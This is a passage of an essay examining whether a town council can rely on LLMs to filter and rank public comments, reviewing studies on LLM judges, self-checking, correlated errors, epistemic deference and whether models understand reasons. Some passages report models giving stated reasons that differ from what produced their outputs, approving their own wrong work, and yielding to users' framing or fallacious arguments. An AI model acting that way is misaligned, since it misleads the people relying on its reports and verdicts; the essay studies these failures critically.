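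Legal arguments are no easier to rank. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, hardly more than the 90 expected by chance. The LLMs acting as judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither annotator did. *BriefMe* (2025) reports a better result for LLMs. One of its authors, who had a relevant background, reviewed how an LLM judge and human assessors had rated summaries of legal arguments. The reviewer scored the LLM's ratings 4.6 out of 5 for fairness and the humans' between 2.4 and 4.2. However, only one person did this review, and that person was on the team that built the LLM judge.

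An LLM could therefore help the council remove the worst of the 2,000 comments, but its ranking of the good ones would be of little use. These tests also don't measure most of what cogency requires. The better of two arguments may still be a bad one, and the council needs to know whether the saving in running costs is enough to justify closure.

### Steady answers and right ones

Consistent verdicts can make a system seem more trustworthy even when it doesn't agree closely with people. The models that Ocampo and colleagues tested changed at most 7.75 per cent of their verdicts over three runs, but their agreement with people was moderate at best. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, found that three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. The LLMs' scores followed their own pattern rather than the humans'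 average.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve the smaller model's moral judgement by training it to argue well, but its verdicts became steadier without becoming more accurate. Because moral arguments have no answer key, the model was rewarded according to its own judgement of which of its arguments were better. Before training, reversing the options changed its verdict on 14.3 per cent of difficult moral choices, and afterwards on 6.6 per cent. But it became slightly more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem, and its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. On a test that presents disputes from both sides, it still sided with whoever was telling the story about 45 per cent of the time.

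The training had rewarded words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of the model's style. A council that judged the two versions by how firm and steady they were would have picked the trained one. The model was small, and training might work better on a larger one, but steadiness would still be poor evidence that it had worked.

A filter also has to withstand bad arguments, since some of the 2,000 comments will contain them. *Follow My Lead* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and two other LLMs classified fallacies better when given step-by-step rules. But a model that can classify a fallacy may still be persuaded by it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) presented LLMs with up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer to a factual question, after checking that the model answered correctly and did not accept a false claim made without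 an argument. Llama 3.1 405B avoided switching to the wrong answer in 77 per cent of trials on average, but in only 29 per cent when the arguments relied on equivocation, which uses one word in two senses.

Shen and colleagues tested models that are now old, and larger models in the same family did better, so current models may resist such arguments much better. The arguments also used invented facts, so a model that changed its answer may have trusted false evidence rather than reasoned badly, though either would be a problem for a council.

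### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose that 20 per cent of the points a system proposes are bad, and that a separate checker misses 10 per cent of those. Then 2 per cent of all proposed points are bad and get through. If the system checks its own points and misses 60 per cent of the bad ones, the figure is 12 per cent. Assuming that no good points are rejected, about one in 41 of the points that reach the council is bad with the separate checker, and about one in eight when the system checks itself.

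Self-checking is likely to do worse because whatever caused a mistake can also cause the system to approve it. If a model's training data often mentions councils' duties to provide public services, the model may invent the legal duty in point (e) and then, for the same reason, rate it as plausible.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured self-checking in ten AI agents that complete computing tasks by typing commands. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution, but caught only 61 per cent of the wrong ones. At that rate, about 8 per cent of all the points in the example would be bad ones that the check missed. When an agent found no fault in its solution, the solution was right only 52 per cent of the time.

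That last figure partly reflects how hard the tasks were. The published rates imply that about three in ten of the first solutions were right. If eight in ten had been right, a clean check of the same quality would have been correct about 90 per cent of the time. On the other hand, these agents could run tests, whose results don't depend on the model's opinion, and there is no such test for whether the famous swimmer is relevant.

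A model might check its own work better in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. It defines a model's "blind spot" as the proportional drop in its correction rate when the error is in its own answer. A model that corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of identical ones in its own answer has a blind spot of about 65 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) draws on the blind-spot finding to argue that a model should review its work in a separate session, where the work is not presented as its own.

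But Tsui had inserted those errors. When he presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. A fresh session therefore does little to catch the mistakes a model actually makes, many of which it may lack the knowledge to recognise. Training can help where right answers exist. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at checking solutions after practice. Relevance and cogency usually have no set of correct answers to train on, which is why De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had to let their model judge its own output.

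The council could use a checker from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. An LLM used as a judge overrated weaker models because it approved mistakes that it would have made too. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

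Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of evidence is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between ten AI judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on pairs of chatbot answers. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each chose the better answer about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right 98 per cent of the time, but it was right 93 per cent of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

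If that correlation also held for judging the council's points, adding a second LLM would help less than one might hope. Suppose that two LLMs each miss 10 per cent of bad points. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same bad point only 1 per cent of the time, but with a correlation of 0.56 they would do so about 6 per cent of the time. Replacing the second LLM with a councillor who misses 30 per cent of bad points, but independently of the first LLM, would reduce the joint rate to 3 per cent, even though she is a much worse judge. In practice, her errors will not be fully independent either, because she and the LLM can both miss a plausible falsehood.

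Choosing judges only for their differences can also reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker open ones, but on their main dataset that mixture was right slightly less often than the three leading models. Judges built on different technologies can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with another kind of automated judge and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors.

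### Scores and pointers

The justification for relying on a system depends partly on what it outputs. Suppose software reads a chest X-ray and reports an 85 per cent probability of pneumonia. The doctor cannot see how the software reached that number, so the number itself is her reason for treating the patient. It is a good reason if about 85 per cent of past patients with that score had pneumonia and this patient is similar to them.

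The councillors' reason for keeping the pool is that the nearest other one is nine miles away, not that the system stated it, and they can check the distance themselves. Once a councillor has looked at a map, they no longer need the system's track record to judge whether the statement is true. This applies Hardwig's distinction between evidence about an expert and evidence about the subject to a machine.

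A pointer only works this way if someone follows it. A councillor who reads "nine miles" and never opens the map is relying on the statement as the doctor relies on the score, and needs the same kind of grounds for trusting it. A system can also turn a score into a pointer by adding something the council can look up. For example, if it rates the argument about running costs at three out of ten, it can add that the argument ignores redundancy pay.

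The distinction matters most when a system filters points for councillors, because they can inspect the points it keeps but must rely on its judgement of relevance for those it discards. The system could list the rejected points in an appendix, with a short reason for each, so that councillors could at least check a sample.

A councillor should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the system recommends repair because of the nine miles, and she has already taken them into account, the recommendation gives her more reason to repair only to the extent that it rests on something else.

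### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own reasons when a more reliable source gives a verdict. On the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski defended for human authorities, the verdict replaces the person's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more reason to weigh alongside them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems and argues for the total evidence view.

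The main case for preemption is the "track-record" argument. If a source is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts, and mixing in your own judgement will only introduce errors. Lange replies that even a superior source can miss something that a layman knows. People may assume that an AI system has taken everything into account because it has usually been right, and it rarely shows hesitation that might make them doubt this. Preemption can also keep people trusting a corrupt source, because it requires them to set aside the reasons they would need to stop. If the system gives only a verdict, people who set aside their own reasons get none to replace them.

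Lange's proposal is to defer by default, except in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A defender of preemption can accept the first three, because they concern whether the source deserves its authority on this question. Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption, allow evidence against a source's credibility to count. The disagreement is over the fourth, where the track-record argument is stronger than it first appears.

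Suppose that the system answers nine in ten yes-or-no questions correctly and a councillor answers seven in ten, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. On average, they disagree on 34 questions in every 100. The system is right on 27 of those and the councillor on seven. If she overrules the system in a random quarter of their disagreements, the share of right answers falls from 90 to 85 per cent. To do better than always deferring, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

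On the total evidence view, if she weighs the two answers correctly, she will follow the system whenever they disagree, but with 79 per cent confidence instead of 90. When they agree, she will be about 95 per cent confident. Under preemption, she would be 90 per cent confident either way. The difference matters if closing the pool is irreversible and she would want to be at least 85 per cent sure first. It also matters when her evidence is unusually strong. If the system's verdict assumes that no school uses the pool, and she watched a school class there on Tuesday, she should not defer to it.

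The total evidence view is therefore the better account of what the evidence supports, but preemption may be the better rule for people who cannot tell their strong reasons from their weak ones. A council could find out whether its members can tell the difference by recording when they overruled the system and how often they were right.

Correlated errors make Lange's third condition less useful than it looks. If the comparably reliable source is another LLM, it will often make the same mistakes as the first, so the council will see no conflict and keep deferring. The fourth condition has a similar weakness. Lange suggests that a user with new information could give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. But if the assessment changes, the user can't tell whether the information justified the change or the model merely went along with the user, as the models in Shen and colleagues'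 experiment did.

### Experts, instruments and records

Some philosophers deny that an AI system can have an expert's authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no duty to follow a system merely because its predictions are accurate. On this view, a person who has properly integrated a system into their own thinking can form a "hybrid" with it, and the hybrid can be an expert. Lange, by contrast, thinks that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and that this is a reason to reject definitions of authority that require beliefs.

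Much of the dispute over whether AI systems count as experts is about words, because people rely on thermometers without calling them experts. But unlike a thermometer, an expert can recognise an unusual case or explain why an objection fails. People who rely on a system without those abilities need some other protection against unusual cases.

Reliabilism offers a way to justify relying on a system without settling whether it is an expert. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even if the believer doesn't understand that process. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply a version called computational reliabilism to people and AI systems working together. Their central case is complementarity, where a person and a system together make smaller errors than either would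 alone. They argue that a history of such results is evidence that the joint process is reliable, so a patient or manager can have grounds to accept its output without understanding the model.

Such a record applies to a particular task, model and way of working, so the council would need to re-examine it if the supplier updates the model or the council stops reading the rejected points. Ferrario and colleagues also note that a poor judge and a poor system can count as complementary just by doing less badly together than apart. An average can also hide worse results for a group of people. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat complementarity as one of several signs of reliability, including whether the process follows accepted standards for the task.

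A track record is harder to get for judgments of relevance. A forecast of visitor numbers can be checked against the real number a year later, but no later event shows whether a consideration was relevant. The council could have a panel label a random sample of the rejected points without seeing the system's verdicts. If the panel read 150 and found none that mattered, the council could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 2 per cent of all the rejected points mattered. When the panel finds none, this limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. The result would be evidence only about points that somebody had raised in a comment, judged by the panel's standard of what matters.

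### Moral advice from a reliable source

Many people find it odd to rely on someone else about right and wrong, though few mind relying on a solicitor about the law. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, give the example of Flora, who is ordering lunch after a conversation about animal welfare and climate change. She could ask an AI system for arguments about eating meat, or simply for the right dish. They worry, among other things, that people who use such systems will form moral beliefs and act on them without adequate reasons.

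In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend has told her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that it is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which involves being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. She could not say, for example, whether her friend's verdict also covers oysters. Hills argues that we need this understanding to justify ourselves to others and to act for the right reasons, so a mature person usually has strong reason not to rely on moral testimony alone.

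In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that answers any moral question reliably. His concern is character. A kind person's beliefs about how to treat others fit with what she notices, feels and wants, whereas a belief taken from the app may have no such connections. Someone relying on the app might do the kind thing without sympathy for the person they are helping. Howell does not conclude that using the app is always wrong. Someone with poor moral judgement may do better by consulting it, but needing to do so still reveals a shortcoming.

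In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deference by appealing to the interests of the people a decision affects. If an adviser is more likely than you to be right, following the advice lowers the risk that you will wrong somebody. Refusing it to understand the matter for yourself exposes others to more risk for the sake of your own moral achievement. If the council is deciding whether to close the only pool that disabled residents can use, those residents have little reason to care whether the councillors fully understand why their decision is right.

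Enoch's argument seems decisive where the stakes for others are high and the adviser is more reliable. But it is hard to establish that an AI system is more reliable. There is even less of a track record on moral questions than on relevance, and people who disagree about morality will also disagree about which adviser has the better record. Hills's and Howell's points hold even if the adviser is more reliable, because they concern the drawbacks of deference, and a decision to defer can be worthwhile despite them.

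### Leaving only relevance to the system

Hills's objection loses most of its force if the system decides what is relevant and people decide what to do. If Flora had asked for the considerations instead of the dish, she could still work out why each one counts and how much, and she would have reasons of her own to give her friends. Much of this help need not involve deferring to the system about values either. O'Neill and colleagues describe an assistant that reminds Flora, before she refuses her grandmother's chicken, that she has previously regretted ignoring the cook's feelings. Flora already believes those feelings matter and has only forgotten to consider them.

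Howell's objection is harder to avoid, because noticing what matters is part of being kind. A person who relies on a system to notice for her may therefore lose a more basic ability than one who occasionally asks it for a verdict. Enoch's argument, however, supports accepting considerations that the system suggests, because an extra one can protect someone the decision-maker would have overlooked, and she can still reject it. The argument gives much less support to letting the system remove considerations, because wrongly removing one can harm the same people without anyone noticing.

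Removing a consideration can also amount to a moral judgment. A filter that discards every comment about people who live outside the town treats their interests as if they don't count, even though it recommends nothing. This could easily happen. In Kilov and colleagues' cat-rescue story, a system asked only whether the home would suit a cat could reasonably discard the signs that the children there were neglected.

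## Whether AI systems understand reasons

If a system is asked about a cat and ignores signs of neglect in the home, it may not understand why neglect matters, or it may just have kept to the question. Successes are equally hard to interpret. If the council's system adds the school swimming lessons to its list as a point against closure, whether it understands that reason depends partly on what "understand" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

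### Four senses and their tests

| Sense | Test, using the swimming lessons |
|---|---|
| Meaning: its words are about something | There is a fact about what "pool" refers to in its output, whatever readers take it to mean. |
| Inference: it draws the right conclusions as the case changes | It drops the point on learning that the schools have moved their lessons elsewhere, and keeps it on learning that the pool has new tiles. |
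| Commitment: it stands behind what it says | When challenged, it gives grounds or withdraws the point and whatever rested on it, and others can hold it to account if the point was false. |
| Caring: the matter makes a difference to it | It looks out for the children when nobody has asked about them, and gives up something else it wants for their sake. |

A person can have some of these without the others. A barrister may argue brilliantly for a client she doesn't care about. A child in the Tuesday class may care a great deal about the lessons without seeing how they affect the council's budget. Understanding a reason well enough to apply, defend and withdraw it mainly requires inference, along with part of commitment, but it does not require caring. It may require meaning, since a system whose words weren't about anything could hardly have a reason in mind.

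### Whether the words mean anything

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises: words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has certain intentions, and LLMs cannot have such intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Pronouns and words such as "tall" work similarly. The argument extends to words that seem unambiguous, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, so something has to settle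 which conventions a speaker is using. A speaker's intentions can be implicit, showing in how her thoughts lead to her words even if she could not describe them.

The second premise rests on how LLMs work. An LLM splits text into tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not units of meaning. It then represents each token as a list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same list whether it means the animal or the club. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so Hattangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in an LLM registers that its numbers stand for words. Training also teaches an LLM only to predict tokens, so any intentions it has must be about tokens.

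These grounds are weaker than the first premise. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the debate, explains that a token's numbers are generic only at the start. Each layer then adjusts them to fit the surrounding words, so the numbers for the two bats can soon differ. The survey also identifies a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This confuses the training goal with a full description of the result. The same type of network can learn about proteins or English, but a model trained on English has learned something different from one trained on proteins.

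To test whether a model has internal states that represent things, researchers check whether they can read a fact from its internal activity, and then whether altering that activity changes the output accordingly. Millière and Buckner describe a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to change a square, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relied on many local rules of thumb rather than one coherent picture of the board. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary LLMs represent the real world in a similar way.

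Other philosophers reject the first premise. On externalist theories, a word's reference depends on its history in a community, which a speaker may not know. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss, use the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but when Lucy repeats the claim she is still talking about Peano, because she got his name from people who use it for him. On this view, an LLM's words could refer for the same reason, since it also got them from people.

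Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. But an LLM is built to continue existing usage, and Koch, one of the philosophers in Millière and Buckner's survey, argues that this design can substitute for the intention. Pepp, another philosopher in the survey, thinks mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a word.

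A photocopy of a book also has meaning, although the copier intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves a text that somebody meant, whereas an LLM composes new ones. They add that if English speakers had meant very different things by the same sentences, the LLM would have learned the same numbers and produced the same outputs. That is true, but externalists would expect it, because they hold that two speakers with identical minds can mean different things by the same words if their communities do.

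Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from LLMs. They say readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the output, and so give it an "ersatz meaning". So even on their view, a councillor who reads that the nearest other pool is nine miles away can check this on a map.

### Whether the reasoning is only an appearance

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) denies that LLMs use the abductive reasoning that Miller describes, which moves from a puzzle to possible explanations. In its stronger form, such reasoning also compares the explanations to find the best. LLMs produce likely continuations of text and cannot check whether those continuations are true. Because people's writing is full of explanations, the continuations often look like explanations too.

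Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an LLM why a car might not start on a cold morning. The LLM suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says that, based on the user's description, the battery is most likely. The user had described nothing except the cold. Floridi and colleagues think the LLM was reproducing a common way of ending such answers and had not compared the possible causes. They expect LLMs to do well when the common explanation is the right one, and to offer a confident guess when it isn't. They conclude that LLMs can propose hypotheses while people verify them.

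They also consider the objection that LLMs outperform people on some reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have seen many similar problems and can fail when the format changes slightly. If so, LLMs would often fail the inference test. Millière and Buckner report evidence on both sides. Leading models prove competition-level theorems and match people at many logic problems, but they have given wrong answers to variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of feathers weighs less than a kilogram of metal.

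People fail such tests as well. Like LLMs, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, but we don't usually conclude that people can't reason. Research on the internal workings of models may explain the mixed results. One network that learned to trace chains of variables in short programs first used shallow shortcuts, then learned a procedure that worked for any variables and values. LLMs can also form a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, but conflicting knowledge about the world, stored elsewhere in the model, can override it. A model may therefore fail to apply a sound rule that it has learned.

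Familiarity with similar examples also becomes a weaker explanation of a model's success as the problems get newer. If one of OpenAI's formally verified proofs is of a new theorem, the model cannot simply have reproduced it. But this is evidence about mathematics, where training can reward right answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether an LLM can tell when a consideration no longer counts against closing a pool.

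Some of the disagreement is over what "reasoning" means. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, which seems to require beliefs. LLMs may not have beliefs. Probes that seemed to detect whether a model treats a statement as true did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. Other philosophers require only that a reasoner use procedures that apply across different subjects. Millière and Buckner find the case for LLM reasoning tenuous on the stricter view and increasingly supported on the looser one, which is all the inference test requires.

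### Seven differences from human judgement

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and claim that LLMs do something different at each.

| Stage | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive and from other people | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, intentions and threats | Split text into tokens |
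| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Use models of cause and effect | Use correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Make judgements that express what they care about and have consequences for them | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

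The differences in grounding and experience are real, though the difference in grounding is smaller for systems that process images and sound. The claims about causality and metacognition are more doubtful. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite large drops in performance on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships as a strong sign that LLMs build no causal models. But an LLM could also reason badly about such cases if it had causal models and used them unreliably.

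They also say that LLMs lack metacognition entirely, and that "I'm not sure" is only a string of words. But in one of the experiments that Millière and Buckner review, LLMs tended to be less confident on logic problems that take people longer. Something in the models therefore tracks difficulty, at least roughly. That confidence is hard to measure, because each of the main methods has known flaws.

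The complaint that a model can defend a judgement only by generating more plausible text would apply to people too, since a councillor can defend hers only by saying more. Her defence should be judged by whether it is good and whether it fits what she says elsewhere.

Moral cases provide better evidence for Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view. In research they cite, a model answered that it would be wrong to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but acceptable to torture one. Whatever reason rules out harassment should rule out torture more firmly. A model that grasped the reason would have applied it to both, so these answers show a clear failure of inference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to align the model with human values caused the failure.

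### Stated reasons and actual ones

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons (its reasons for doing something). They start from the premise that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them, and they defend their conclusion against four objections.

One way to develop the argument is to ask why a system works well. If it lists swimming lessons for towns where schools use the pool and leaves them out elsewhere, "because schools use it" explains the output well and is much more useful than a list of calculations. But "because the chlorine was low" also explains why a working pump doses chlorine, and it doesn't show that the pump reasons. Such an explanation is more convincing evidence of reasoning if the system passes the inference test, though it still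 doesn't show that the system is committed to its claims or cares about swimmers.

Such an explanation also has to identify what produced the output. A system might list the lessons because similar lists usually mention schools, and then give a different reason when asked. People do something similar, if Krügel and colleagues are right that they often decide a moral dilemma first and attribute their decision to the argument afterwards.

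Many recent models write out a "reasoning trace" before answering, and this improves their answers. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 experiments by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues in which a trace's content and logical validity correlated surprisingly little with whether the answer was right. Models trained on invalid or nonsensical traces could even do better. When a person writes out a proof, each line is normally an input to the next, but a model's trace may help in some other way. A councillor who checks every step of a trace may therefore learn little about whether the answer is sound.

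These experiments compared traces with right answers rather than with the causes of the models' answers. A more direct test of causes is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did this by reversing the order of two arguments. Whenever the reversal changed a model's choice, the order had influenced that choice, so an explanation that cited only the merits of the chosen argument would have been incomplete.

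In some designs, the reasons an AI system gives are likely to differ from the reasons behind its output. In Ma and colleagues' admissions system, the LLM that talked to users had not produced the figures. If a user asked why Americans gained points, the LLM could offer a sensible justification that had played no part in the calculation.

Models also revise their claims inconsistently. A system that understood its reasons would withdraw bad ones no matter who had stated them, and keep good ones under pressure. The blind spot that Tsui measured suggests that models keep their mistakes, while the fallacies that swayed the models in Shen and colleagues' study suggest that they also abandon true claims. Newer models may do both less often.

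### The space of reasons

Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it. This is the space of justifying what one says. Robert Brandom developed this idea into an account of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons.

Suppose a councillor asserts that the nearest other pool is nine miles away. She commits herself to that claim, so she must not also say that there is a pool in the next village, and she must give grounds if anyone asks. She also entitles her colleagues to use the claim in their own arguments and to refer doubters to her. A colleague who believes that few pensioners can travel more than five miles may conclude that most pensioners would stop swimming, even if the councillor does not share that belief. Each of them keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled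 to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this account to LLMs and concludes that their outputs enter into human assessment, but that LLMs keep no score themselves. This seems too strong as a claim about what they can do, since the debating system CONSIDER tracks a user's position in order to argue against it, which is at least an imitation of scorekeeping. It is harder to say that CONSIDER has a score of its own to lose. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the different difficulty that Brandom's theory deals in separate propositions while LLMs process continuous quantities. This makes his theory an awkward description of how LLMs work, but it doesn't settle whether they can take part in the game.

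In *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, Heinrichs and Knell (2021) argue that AI systems cannot understand reasons. They begin by describing why the systems appear to. Amazon's recommendations look like claims to know what a customer will like, and people use them as premises. For example, "Amazon recommended it" is an acceptable answer to "How do you know you'll like this book?" But anyone who makes a claim is obliged to give reasons for it, and the system gives none. A customer can discuss a book with a bookseller but not with a recommendation engine. Heinrichs and Knell think this explains why some people feel that aliens have entered the space of reasons.

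They answer that nothing has entered, because a speaker can undertake a commitment only if it understands itself as owing something to others, and present systems most likely can't do this. The systems are therefore tools. A diagnosis from an AI system is evidence, like a thermometer reading, and the doctor who relies on it is the one making the claim. She also has to be able to give reasons for it, which she can't do if the system is completely opaque.

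Part of this argument is out of date, because users can now ask chatbots for reasons and get them. The point about commitment still stands, but Heinrichs and Knell admit that nobody may know which capacity a system would need or how to detect it. They note that Brandom himself considers the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation, quite appropriate. They disagree with him because they think faking a conversation falls short of exchanging reasons.

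In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) takes a position closer to Brandom's. He argues that the complexity of neural networks doesn't stop AI systems from being rational agents, and that any system able to play Brandom's game belongs in the space of reasons. The first point only slightly weakens Heinrichs and Knell's argument. They use complexity mainly to explain why people mistake outputs for claims and why users can't answer for those outputs, but they exclude AI systems because the systems lack commitment. The second point is a more serious challenge because it would make the ability to play the game enough for inclusion.

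A 2026 article, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", argues that LLMs don't really take part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, summarises the argument and extends it. The argument relies on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in line with one. When adults correct a child's use of a word, they treat her as having made a mistake that she must answer for. Training on human feedback also corrects an LLM, but only by changing which words it is likely to produce. The article accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but describes these outputs as simulations of assertion.

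Sambrotta considers other ways to classify chatbot outputs. A chatbot might assert things on someone's behalf, but usually no identifiable person vouches for what it says. It might make early, partial assertions as a small child does, but that would require some grasp of the norms of assertion. He proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for outputs that have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitments that assertions carry.

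The contrast with the child is less decisive than it looks, because correction changes a child's brain too, and a description of those changes wouldn't mention norms either. Sambrotta also holds that performance alone cannot show that a system takes part in the practice, so it is hard to know what would change his mind.

A stronger ground for doubting that AI systems understand reasons is that they are not answerable for the reasons they give in the way people are. A councillor who invents a legal duty has a reputation to protect, and her colleagues can demand an apology and stop trusting her. If an LLM invents one, the consequences fall on the council and perhaps the supplier. People can record the model's errors and rely on it less, but this no more makes the model answerable than it would a faulty thermometer.

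### Whether anything matters to them

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that an LLM does not care about truth, moral implications or outcomes, and that training on human feedback only makes it behave as if it had preferences. They may be right, but they infer this largely from the fact that the model performs calculations. That inference is weak without explaining why calculations could never amount to caring.

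The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a better argument, which Millière and Buckner report. He thinks many agents built on LLMs arguably have goals, because they adjust what they do to achieve them. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most LLM agents don't have desires in this sense, because their designers specified their goals.

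An AI system's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it understands reasons. O'Neill and colleagues imagine an assistant that reminds Flora of her grandmother's feelings without being asked, which meets half of the test for caring. But the assistant could do this without any concern for the grandmother, because its makers programmed it to. The other half, giving up something it wants, applies only to a system that already wants things.

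There are not yet good grounds for thinking that LLMs pass the test for caring. On present evidence, they fail the full test for commitment, because they give and withdraw reasons inconsistently and do not answer for what they say. Whether their words have meaning remains in dispute, and better models are unlikely to settle the question while philosophers disagree about whether meaning requires a speaker's intentions. Current systems pass the test for inference in part. They do best in mathematics and formal logic, and are much less dependable when they have to carry moral reasons over from one case to another.

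## Whether a reason is worth less when its source does not understand it

Suppose that the system adds the school swimming lessons to the council's list without any understanding of why they count against closure. The councillors ring the schools, learn that 300 children a week use the pool, and decide that this matters a great deal. It is hard to see how the system's ignorance makes their reason any weaker. The thought behind this is the argument from source independence, which has two premises:

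1. Whether a consideration is true, relevant and sufficient does not depend on who or what put it forward.
2. A person who evaluates a consideration for herself accepts it because of those qualities and not because of its source.

If both premises hold, someone who evaluates a consideration for herself has no less reason to value it when its source does not understand it. This does not imply that all sources are equally worth consulting, or that anyone may accept a consideration without evaluating it.

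The first premise also has exceptions, because some considerations are partly about the person who offers them. If a pensioner writes that she would be lonely without her Thursday swim, her letter is good evidence that closing the pool would hurt somebody. The same sentence from an LLM is no evidence that anybody would be lonely. Similarly, a promise that a swimming club will pay for half the repairs is a reason to repair the pool only if the club made it. The premise is safest for claims that other people can check, such as the distance to the next pool.

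### Telling people and getting them to see

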